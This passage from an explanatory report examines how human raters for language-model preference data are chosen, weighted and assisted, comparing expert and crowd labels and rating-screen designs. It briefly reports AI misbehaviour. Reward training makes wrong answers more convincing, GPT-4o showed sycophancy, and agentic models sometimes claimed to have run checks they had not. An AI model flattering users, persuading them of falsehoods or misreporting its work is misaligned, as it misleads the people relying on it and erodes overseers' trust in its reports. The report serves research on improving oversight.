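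Each of these corrections removes the effect of a feature that the site's staff can count, such as headings or emoji. A style correction would not reduce the advantage of a false explanation that is of ordinary length and written in plain paragraphs.

Votes on expert-level prompts rank some models differently. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores for 139 models in December 2025, after the style correction. The table shows the starkest example, with scores converted into how often voters are expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.5.

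| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Voters should prefer Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | 49% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | 65% |

GPT-4o, the model in the sycophancy episode, scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, depending on the version. Models that reason at length before answering typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts, while other models typically scored 9 points lower.

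The two sets of votes differ in their questions as well as their voters, so the contrast may not mean that experts are less swayed by polished answers. Two models may both answer an easy question well, leaving voters only style to choose by, while a hard question exposes a real difference in ability. The advantage of reasoning models fits this explanation. LMArena also chose this example because the contrast was so large, and most models moved much less.

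LMArena also did not test what its voters knew. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how the site sorts votes by the expertise and occupation that the prompts reflect, so a patient who pastes in a technical question from a medical forum could count as an expert. Scale Labs has a somewhat better measure for the 108,176 prompts it studied, because it took voters' job titles from their résumés. But voters with different jobs ask different questions, so a site would have to show the same answers to experts and laypeople to isolate the effect of knowledge.

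In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of claims in models' answers. Arena labelled more than two million claims from real conversations, including 1.3 million from about 130,000 text comparisons. By default, accuracy makes up 25% of the combined score. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a claim counts as accurate if credible online sources support it, and visitors have to switch this ranking on.

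These labels could be more useful for research than the ranking itself. Analysts could use them to estimate how many votes an answer loses for each false claim, and whether long answers lose fewer votes for their errors. That would give a value for the weight on correctness, a, which the style regressions could not provide.

Newer models do not seem to be getting steadily more misleading. In October 2026, Arena published an Alignment Index of 27 models, based on 90,000 sessions in which the models did tasks for users. Arena found improvement from one generation to the next, although even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Developers change many things besides the human ratings between generations, so this trend doesn't show whether training on the ratings makes models more misleading.

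### An experiment that varies the raters

Wen and colleagues' tests with judges show that training on a signal modelled on human judgement can make wrong answers more convincing, at least when the signal is hard to satisfy honestly. The GPT-4o episode makes a similar effect plausible in deployed systems. Ratings from non-experts plausibly do more damage than ratings from experts, but none of these studies trained one model on each and compared them.

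A decisive experiment would start with a model that has access to the facts it needs. Experts and non-experts, sorted by a short test on the subject, would label the same pairs of answers. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on each group's labels and a third copy on gold labels. All three copies would get the same amount of optimisation, since more optimisation can amplify a bias. Researchers would also repeat each training run several times, because a single run can produce a model with an odd strategy, such as always answering "A".

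New judges, again both experts and non-experts, would assess the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The false acceptance rates should cover only questions that all the copies got wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers should also report how many of all the answers were both wrong and accepted, because a copy could make fewer errors but make each one more convincing. To detect a difference between false acceptance rates of 60% and 70%, they would need at least 350 judgements of wrong answers per copy.

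If the copy trained on non-experts' labels misled people more than the one trained on experts' labels, developers would have a reason to pay for expert raters. If both misled people equally, and more than the copy trained on gold labels did, the problem would be rewarding human approval at all. Developers would then gain more from changing the task, for example by training models to write answers that people can check, than from changing the raters.

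## Choosing, routing and weighting raters

Developers who want expert judgement in their preference data have to find the experts, choose which answers to send them, and decide how much weight to give an expert's vote relative to a crowd's.

### How companies test for expertise

Many companies first screen raters by education and a short interview. Mercor, a recruitment firm that supplies experts to AI companies, offered $50 to $60 an hour in its job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Applicants needed either a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience, or a master's degree, finished or under way. They then had a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a short paid assessment. This selects for general ability, but not for knowledge of a particular subject, such as blood-pressure drugs.

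For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) needed people to judge AI answers to college-level questions in 30 subjects, so the labelling firm Surge AI recruited experts for each subject separately, at $250 an hour. An answer key already showed which final answers were right, and the experts checked the reasoning behind them. The researchers then dropped 40% of the examples because their reasoning was flawed even though the final answer was correct.

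Trial items with known answers test knowledge most directly, but the choice of items matters a lot. The table shows how the invented expert and non-expert from the two-weight formula would do on ten trial pairs.

| Trial pairs | Pass mark | Experts who pass | Non-experts who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer fluent, wrong answer plain | 9 of 10 | 83% | 66% |
| Right answer plain, wrong answer fluent | 6 of 10 | 98% | 3% |

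Even with a stricter pass mark, the easier test separates experts from non-experts poorly, since 45% of experts and 28% of non-experts would get full marks. Developers therefore need someone who knows the subject to write trial pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one.

### From generalists to specialists

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalist "tutors" who helped train its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The company said it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). In March 2026 it was recruiting bankers and credit analysts, but by June it had paused specialist hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses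 Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

Demand for specialists kept growing elsewhere. In January 2026, Mercor's website listed an average rate of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day (Fortune, 2026). By August, the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026 (Riley, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied MultiPref's raters, and recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

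These figures show what companies spend, not whether their labels are more accurate. Contractors also write test questions and model answers, so only part of the money goes on ratings. The word "expert" also means different things at different companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count, compares advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance that was open to US residents in December 2026. The median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The two firms seem unlikely to have been recruiting people with the same knowledge.

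### Sending each question to someone who knows the subject

A developer who has hired pharmacists and tax lawyers still has to send each question to the right one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, describe this formally by adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) · (r_A − r_B))

Here β is the rater's reliability on this pair, which is high when the rater knows the subject and close to zero when the rater is guessing. The training program cannot observe β, so it has to infer which raters to ask about which subjects.

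Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters were each reliable in a different part of the task. The table gives average scores over five runs, out of a possible 1,000.

| How the program chose a rater for each pair | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most reliable rater for that pair | 756 | 890 |

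The improvement in walking is clear. The balancing scores varied so much from run to run that chance could explain the difference.

Some pairs fell outside every rater's area because they compared a situation one rater understood with a situation only another did. When the researchers favoured pairs of similar situations that were also hard for the reward model to judge, scores rose a little further, to 794 and 939. A similar problem occurs with chatbots when a question spans two fields, such as whether a patient can deduct the cost of a drug from tax.

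The experiment made routing easier than it is in practice, because the researchers gave the program each rater's true β. But it may also understate the benefit of routing, because β never falls below zero and so the worst simulated rater guesses at random. The non-expert in the two-weight formula does worse than that, choosing the fluent wrong answer 73% of the time. Sending that pair of answers to an expert removes a bias as well as some noise.

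Progress on estimating β for real people has been slow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that many methods still assume a rater is equally expert in every context. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that estimates how each rater's expertise varies with the context. However, this method needs trusted labels to choose between versions of the reward model.

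### Dividing work between people and AI raters

Routing can also decide whether a person needs to see a pair at all. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels for the pairs in MultiPref, and scored each model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They used the results to build another model that predicted a mixture's score from the features of the pairs given human labels in it. They then looked for the mixture with the highest predicted score.

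A reward model trained on that mixture did better than one trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The method is useful because it measures how labels affect the finished reward model instead of assuming that human labels are better. But it can only be as good as the test it optimises for, and it chose between human and AI labels, not between experts and crowdworkers. The same procedure could treat expert, crowd and AI labels as three sources, provided that the test included enough fluent wrong answers to reveal the difference.

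*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a small number of careful human labels to guide a very large number of AI labels. The human raters had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts. The researchers then tested a reward model on the human-labelled pairs. They fetched eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction, and two for a correct prediction made with 75% confidence. Language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

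The researchers repeated this eight times, then used the resulting reward model to help filter tens of millions of existing pairs. The largest of their final reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. Because each human label influences many AI labels, an hour of a pharmacist's time could improve thousands of them, but an error by a rater misled by a persuasive answer would spread in the same way.

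### Estimating reliability from agreement

Developers who already have several ratings per pair can try to work out which raters to believe. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of every pair, for example by majority vote.
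2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a tie when A is better.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With two options and no ties, a rater who seems to be right a share p of the time gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time counts 2.6 times as much as someone who is right 70% of the time, and someone who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. This works well against careless raters, whose random clicks agree with other raters only by chance.

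The method works badly when most raters make the same mistake, because it measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose the invented expert and four of the non-experts label many pairs in which the right answer is plainly worded and the wrong one is fluent. The expert is right 82% of the time and the others 27%, but their votes would fit equally well if the expert were right 18% of the time and the others 73%. A loop that starts from the majority vote will settle on the second, false set of accuracies.

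The method then counts the expert's vote as evidence for the opposite answer. A simple majority of this panel is right 25% of the time, and the reweighted vote only 10%. If weighted by the raters' true reliabilities, the same five votes would be right 90% of the time.

Real datasets contain easier pairs as well, which makes the failure less dramatic but harder to notice. If the fluent answer is right in nine pairs out of ten, and the consensus settles on the fluent answer every time, the raters look like this:

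| Rater | Actually right | Agrees with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91% | 85% |
| Non-expert | 82% | 87% |

The expert now seems slightly less reliable than everyone else, because disagreeing with them on the tenth pair counts as a mistake. Developers can avoid this by adding pairs whose true labels they know, but these have to include plain right answers, for the same reason that trial items do.

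Huang and colleagues add a step that gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. A unanimous pair counts up to twice as much as an evenly split one. They report better results than with standard training, which is plausible if much of the disagreement in their data was noise. But a pair would also get the highest weight if every rater preferred the wrong answer because it was fluent.

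### Learning whom to trust during training

Some newer methods estimate reliability while they train the reward model. Hosseini and colleagues give each rater a trust value α, which multiplies the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α · (r_A − r_B))

A positive α means the rater's choices tend to match the reward model, and a value near zero means the choices carry no information. If α is negative, the rater consistently prefers the worse option, so the method reverses those choices and learns from them. Unlike the usual form of Dawid and Skene's method, this method does not require several people to label the same pair.

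In simulations with three reliable raters and one who systematically chose the worse option, Hosseini and colleagues' method learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200. The researchers explain that reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data are not enough to determine which version is true. Their method starts by trusting all raters equally, so the majority determines the direction.

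However, a swayed non-expert is not adversarial on every pair, and a single trust value cannot describe such a person. In the invented example, the expert has weights of 2 on correctness and 0.5 on fluency, while the non-expert has 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the expert's weights by a single number cannot produce the non-expert's. A method with one number per rater can therefore give the non-expert's opinion less weight, but it can't separate the rater's limited knowledge from their attraction to polish. To do that, it would need at least two numbers per rater and some known answers to identify which number measures correctness.

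*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model with four parts that can learn different standards. The model blends the parts differently for each item, instead of forcing all raters' criteria into one reward. On simulated robot tasks, it had the best average results in every group of tasks tested, though not on every task. This approach could stop a reward model from averaging an expert's standard with a layperson's, but it doesn't identify which standard is the expert's.

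### When a minority knows better

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than people predicted. The idea is that people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't realise they could be wrong.

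Suppose 30 pharmacists and 70 laypeople compare the two replies about ibuprofen. All the pharmacists choose the curt, correct reply and all the laypeople choose the polished, wrong one. Everyone also predicts what share of the group will choose the polished reply.

| | Laypeople predict | Pharmacists predict | Average prediction | Actual share | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists expect the mistake | 90% | 75% | 85.5% | 70% | The curt reply |
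| Pharmacists do not expect it | 60% | 40% | 54% | 70% | The polished reply |

In the first row, the polished reply gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule overturns a 70% majority. In the second row, the pharmacists assume most people will spot the error, so the rule confirms the majority's mistake. Experts who overestimate what others know would cause this failure.

Developers do not seem to have adopted the rule for preference data. One obstacle is that they usually collect only a few ratings per pair. With five raters, chance typically moves the actual share by about 20 percentage points, more than the 15.5-point gap in the first row. Asking raters for predictions also takes extra time on every pair.

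The closest application is in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses an earlier scoring rule of Prelec's, the Bayesian truth serum, to train a model to be less sycophantic. That rule also rewards answers that are more common than predicted. According to the paper, the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero if people already know how opinion divides, or if they give the same answer for different reasons. Raters could easily do the latter, since one may choose a reply for its facts and another may choose the same reply for its headings.

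### What a fixed budget buys

If a comparison takes five minutes, a label costs about $21 from an expert paid $250 an hour and $1 from a crowdworker paid $12 an hour. For a pair with a plainly written correct answer and a fluent wrong one, a developer can spend about $21 on either one expert label, which is right 82% of the time, or a majority vote of 21 crowdworkers.

If the crowdworkers know little but polish does not affect them, each is right 62% of the time and their majority 88%, so the crowd is the better buy. If polish sways them as in the two-weight formula, their majority is right about 1% of the time. The value of cheap labels therefore depends much more on whether raters make the same errors than on the price.

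With a whole dataset, a developer also has to decide where to use the experts. Suppose a developer has $5,000 and 1,000 pairs. The fluent answer is right in 900 of them and wrong in the other 100, the "tricky" pairs. The dataset includes 200 medical pairs, and 80 of these are tricky.

| Plan | Pairs labelled | Ordinary pairs labelled correctly | Tricky pairs labelled correctly | All labels correct |
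|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five crowd labels on every pair | 1,000 | 887 of 900 | 12 of 100 | 90% |
| One expert label each on 238 random pairs | 238 | 198 of 214 | 19 of 24 | 91% |
| Experts on 200 random pairs, one crowd label on the rest | 1,000 | 801 of 900 | 38 of 100 | 84% |
| Experts on the 200 medical pairs, one crowd label on the rest | 1,000 | 798 of 900 | 71 of 100 | 87% |

The last plan produces fewer correct labels overall than the crowd, but it gets more than five times as many tricky pairs right. It is probably the best of the four for a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding fluent errors. Its extra mistakes on ordinary pairs are mostly random, whereas the crowd's mistakes on tricky pairs all favor the fluent wrong answer.

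The plan depends on knowing that the tricky pairs are mostly medical. Disagreement among crowdworkers doesn't reliably identify tricky pairs, because swayed raters often agree with each other. With three crowd labels per pair, 39% of the tricky pairs would get a unanimous vote for the wrong answer, while about 31% of the ordinary pairs would get a split vote. It would be better to have experts and crowdworkers label the same small sample from each subject, then spend the expert budget on the subjects where experts most often disagree with the crowd.

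### Limits of relying on experts

All these methods assume that someone in the pool can tell which answer is right. But expertise is narrow, and even a single answer can go beyond it. A reply about ibuprofen may also discuss the patient's kidney disease, diet and insurance, yet a pharmacist rating it gives one label for the whole reply. Specialists in the right field can also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about mental-health replies, so one expert's label is not automatically a gold label.

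Experts may be the wrong people to judge matters of taste, since graduates of prestigious universities are a poor sample of chatbot users. Developers could send different questions about the same answers to different groups of raters. For example, pharmacists could judge correctness and a representative panel could judge tone. Yasunaga and colleagues' rating form would suit this, because raters mark whether each answer is correct before choosing the better one.

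A harder limit appears when the model is more accurate than the expert. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 79% of the time. An expert who always rejects answers that contradict their own would therefore mostly teach the model to be wrong. To improve such a model, experts have to be better at checking its answers than at producing their own, and how well they can check depends on what they can see when judging.

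## Changing what the rater sees and in what order

A developer can also keep the same raters and redesign their screen, for example by showing evidence beside an answer or by requiring raters to form a view before they read it. Most research on such changes concerns people who take advice from an AI, but researchers at Google DeepMind ran a large set of experiments with paid raters.

### Fact-checking with an AI's help

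In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers selected raters on Prolific for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, and let them search the web. The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

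The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of usable runs that reached that verdict.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
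| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with the raters' majority vote where its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper lists 84.7% for the majority vote, without an explanation for the difference. With either figure, the AI was more accurate than the raters overall. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

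Splitting the work by confidence doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. By the published percentages, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 were on sentences that the split leaves to the AI. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. With preference data, an LLM judge biased toward polished answers may also be very confident when it prefers a polished answer that is wrong. A developer could guard against this by having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts too.

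### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which help worked by giving nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and comparing them with a group that had no help. The next table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. For raters without help, "agreed" means that they happened to reach the same verdict as the AI. The 55% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy.

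| What raters saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 38.5% | 33 points | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 43 points | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 55% | about 31 points | 69.8% |

Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters much more inclined to agree with the AI, but no better than unassisted raters at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Quotations without a verdict did improve their ability to tell them apart. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters. A verdict on its own also seemed to lower accuracy, but not significantly.

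This is probably because raters can adopt a verdict without reading anything else, and because the reasoning interprets the evidence for them, sometimes wrongly. A rater who sees only quotations still has to decide what they show. The AI drew the wrong conclusion on about four in ten of these sentences, but the quotations may be sound even in those cases. They were also copied word for word from web pages, so the AI could choose poor quotations but not invent them. This fits Fok and Weld's view that supporting material helps when it lets people verify an answer.

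Raters relied too much on the AI's output despite warnings in several places on their screens that it could be misleading. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes separate experiments in which people classified geometric shapes with AI advice. Telling them to be sceptical of the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead raters is strong (p < 0.001). The benefit of quotations is less certain, although they were the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, at least one result that strong, in either direction, would appear by chance nearly one time in five.

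### When the help stops working

Practice may account for most of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, a possibility that Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The raters who produced the higher figure worked later, and many could have taken part before. In a further round, raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Splitting the work by confidence then gave 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations, only 0.2 points apart.

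Some help made these practised raters less accurate. On the low-confidence sentences, raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, while those who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time (p = 0.004). Perhaps practised raters can find good evidence themselves, so the AI's searches help them little, while its verdict can still lead them away from a correct judgement.

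Some of the effect attributed to practice may come from raters spending longer on each sentence. They completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and about 13 in the last, although three of the four groups in the last round also had the AI's output to read.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

A screen can also be designed to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever an AI suggests. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice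 and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. So forcing made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also led them to reject some good advice. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

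Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people tended to resist wrong advice best when using the ones they liked and trusted least. A developer who chose the design raters preferred might therefore pick one that makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

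Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That holds for the complete answer, which included the replacement ingredient, but the gains were closer for spotting the ingredient to remove. When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy on that part rose by 21 points among people who enjoy such thinking and by 17 among those who don't.

The meal task suits cognitive forcing because most people know something about carbohydrates. When a question is beyond them, stopping to think may not help much because they have little knowledge to draw on. Results from harder tasks are mixed. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two medical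 experiments without AI. A checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one, and training in forcing strategies made no difference in the other.

Withholding part of an explanation is a milder form of forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. They followed wrong AI suggestions less often with a partial explanation than with none, and least often with a full one. People can check a path or a spelling correction for themselves, so hiding part of the explanation removed useful information. Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that a rating screen should hold back the AI's verdict and show material that raters can check.

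A rater could write a short answer to the user's question before reading the two candidates. The dermatology study offers some support for this order, because people in it tended to defer more when they saw the AI's advice first. But nobody in these experiments was choosing between two long answers.

### Separate scores and matched styles

Many rating forms ask for one overall choice, which mixes correctness with style. Some developers already separate the two in their instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset, list correctness and formatting separately and tell raters to search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct.

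Separate scores don't help much if raters fail to notice the errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions, with deliberate mistakes in some of the answers. Several mistakes, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, took no expertise to spot. Crowdworkers compared the answers and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one side wins from the gap between two ratings.

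Among answers of about 50 words, the ratings imply that crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors about 55% of the time. The figure was 51% when they scored accuracy separately, but separate scoring improved GPT-4's judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that their crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts apart from their overall impression, and suggest that precise instructions, more examples and knowledgeable raters could help.

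Written criteria may also make people stricter without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. In *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (2018), crowdworkers gave answers lower ratings when they had explicit criteria than when they had none. Separate scores are still needed if experts are to judge correctness and other people are to judge style.

Another option is to remove the differences in style before anyone votes. An AI could rewrite both replies as plain text of similar length, and someone would check that the claims stayed the same. In the two-weight formula, this would raise the invented non-expert's chance of picking a plain right answer over a fluent wrong one from 27% to 62%. No rater study cited here tests this rewriting directly.

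Wu and Aji's longer answers were all about 100 words, yet the crowd's ratings imply only a 59% chance of choosing a correct answer over one with several major errors. For their 20 "experts", who had master's degrees but no special knowledge of the questions, the chance was 83%. Matching answers for length removes a reason to choose the wrong one, but raters still need to read carefully and know enough to recognise the right one.

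Developers can also adjust for style afterwards. When testing a reward model, *WorldPM* (2025) explained people's choices using a weighted sum of the model's score and measured differences in style. This avoids rewriting but, like Arena's corrections, covers only features that someone has thought to measure.

### Letting raters decline to judge

If a rater has no idea which reply is right, a blank is better than a biased label. Adding a button marked "I cannot judge this" is not enough, because people rarely use one when an AI has already supplied an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that its advice was almost always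 wrong.

In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask one. In another, the advice appeared unrequested, as answers do on a rating screen, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, advice raised the average from about 30 to 76 out of 100, although people with AI were right far less often.

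Raters who see two conflicting replies might be more willing to admit ignorance than people who see a single answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this. Some rating projects discourage raters from admitting ignorance. Jain and colleagues, for example, asked raters to avoid the option "Can't confidently assess" and counted its use as an error.

Pay could make declining more attractive, if developers set the amounts carefully. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. When the advice appeared automatically, this scheme raised the share of questions declined from 1% to 7%. It would give raters no reason to decline a choice between two replies, because a random guess also earns nothing on average. If developers want raters to decline whenever they are less than 75% sure, the penalty for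 a wrong choice has to be three times the reward for a right one. Even then, raters will keep answering if a fluent reply has made them overconfident.

Asking raters how much they know about a question may work better before they see the replies. People were far more willing to admit ignorance when they had not seen an AI's answer, so raters who have seen only the question may answer more honestly.

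### More time, web access and pay for accuracy

Raters with more time can look things up, but this does not always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

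After their research, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, and they did no better than the others.

Web evidence seems to have helped Jain and colleagues' raters more than Recchia and colleagues' raters, probably because the questions were different. A single factual sentence may match a passage on a web page, while a question about contract law may require someone to apply a rule to a new case. Recchia and colleagues had also written or altered their questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording. The order may have mattered too, since people who already know the AI's answer may mostly look for evidence that supports it.

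Lengthy research by raters is also expensive. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, not much less than the $21 that a five-minute expert label might cost. For questions like these, a developer would probably do better to pay the expert.

Bonuses for accuracy have had inconsistent effects:

- Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but the bonus did not stop raters from overrelying on the AI's reasoning and verdict.
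- Recchia and colleagues offered their second wave of freelancers $15 for each correct answer. Those without the checklist scored 74%, the same as in the first wave, although other instructions had changed as well.
- Marcoccia and colleagues' small rewards and penalties doubled accuracy from 7% to 14% when the AI's advice appeared automatically, which was still well below the accuracy of people without AI.

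Bonuses can make raters try harder, but don't give them any knowledge of the subject. The bonuses also need to be tied to the right benchmark. If developers pay raters for agreeing with the majority, and the majority favours polished answers, raters are rewarded for favouring those answers too.

### A rating screen for the ibuprofen question

The table applies these results to the patient who takes lisinopril and asks about ibuprofen. The rater is a layperson.

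| Step | What the rater sees or does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees only the question, and writes a one-line answer or "I don't know" | Borrowed from advice-taking, where answering first reduced overreliance (Buçinca and colleagues) and people without AI admitted ignorance more often (Marcoccia and colleagues) |
| 2 | Reads both replies as plain text of similar length, in random order | No direct test; the two-weight formula predicts a benefit |
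| 3 | Sees the claim on which the replies conflict, with quotations from drug references and no AI verdict | Experiments with raters (Jain and colleagues), but on single sentences |
| 4 | Marks each reply "correct", "wrong" or "I cannot judge this", and selects the quotation that decided it | Separate scores did not help crowdworkers spot errors (Wu and Aji); declining is borrowed from advice-taking; selecting a quotation is untested |
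| 5 | Sees the original layouts and chooses the clearer reply | No direct test; it keeps the style judgement out of the correctness label |
| 6 | Earns a bonus on hidden pairs with known answers, some with a plain right reply and a fluent wrong one | Mixed results from raters and from advice-taking |

A rater who has never heard of lisinopril would write "I don't know" at step 1. At step 3, the screen would show that one reply warns of kidney damage and the other rules out any interaction. If a quotation describes the risk to the kidneys, the rater can mark the long reply wrong without knowing any pharmacology. If the quotations cover only ibuprofen and back pain, the rater can't tell from them which reply is right and should choose "I cannot judge this", which would send the pair to a pharmacist. The pair should also go to a pharmacist if a rater who wrote "I don't know" marks a reply correct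 or wrong without selecting a quotation.

Nobody has tested these steps together, and they would take longer than a single click. Before adopting the new screen, a developer could randomly assign raters to the old or new version and compare their labels on pairs whose right answers pharmacists have already agreed on. The developer should repeat the comparison every few months with the same raters, because quotations that help a beginner may not help someone who has checked a thousand replies.

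## Debate, critiques and breaking the task into checkable parts

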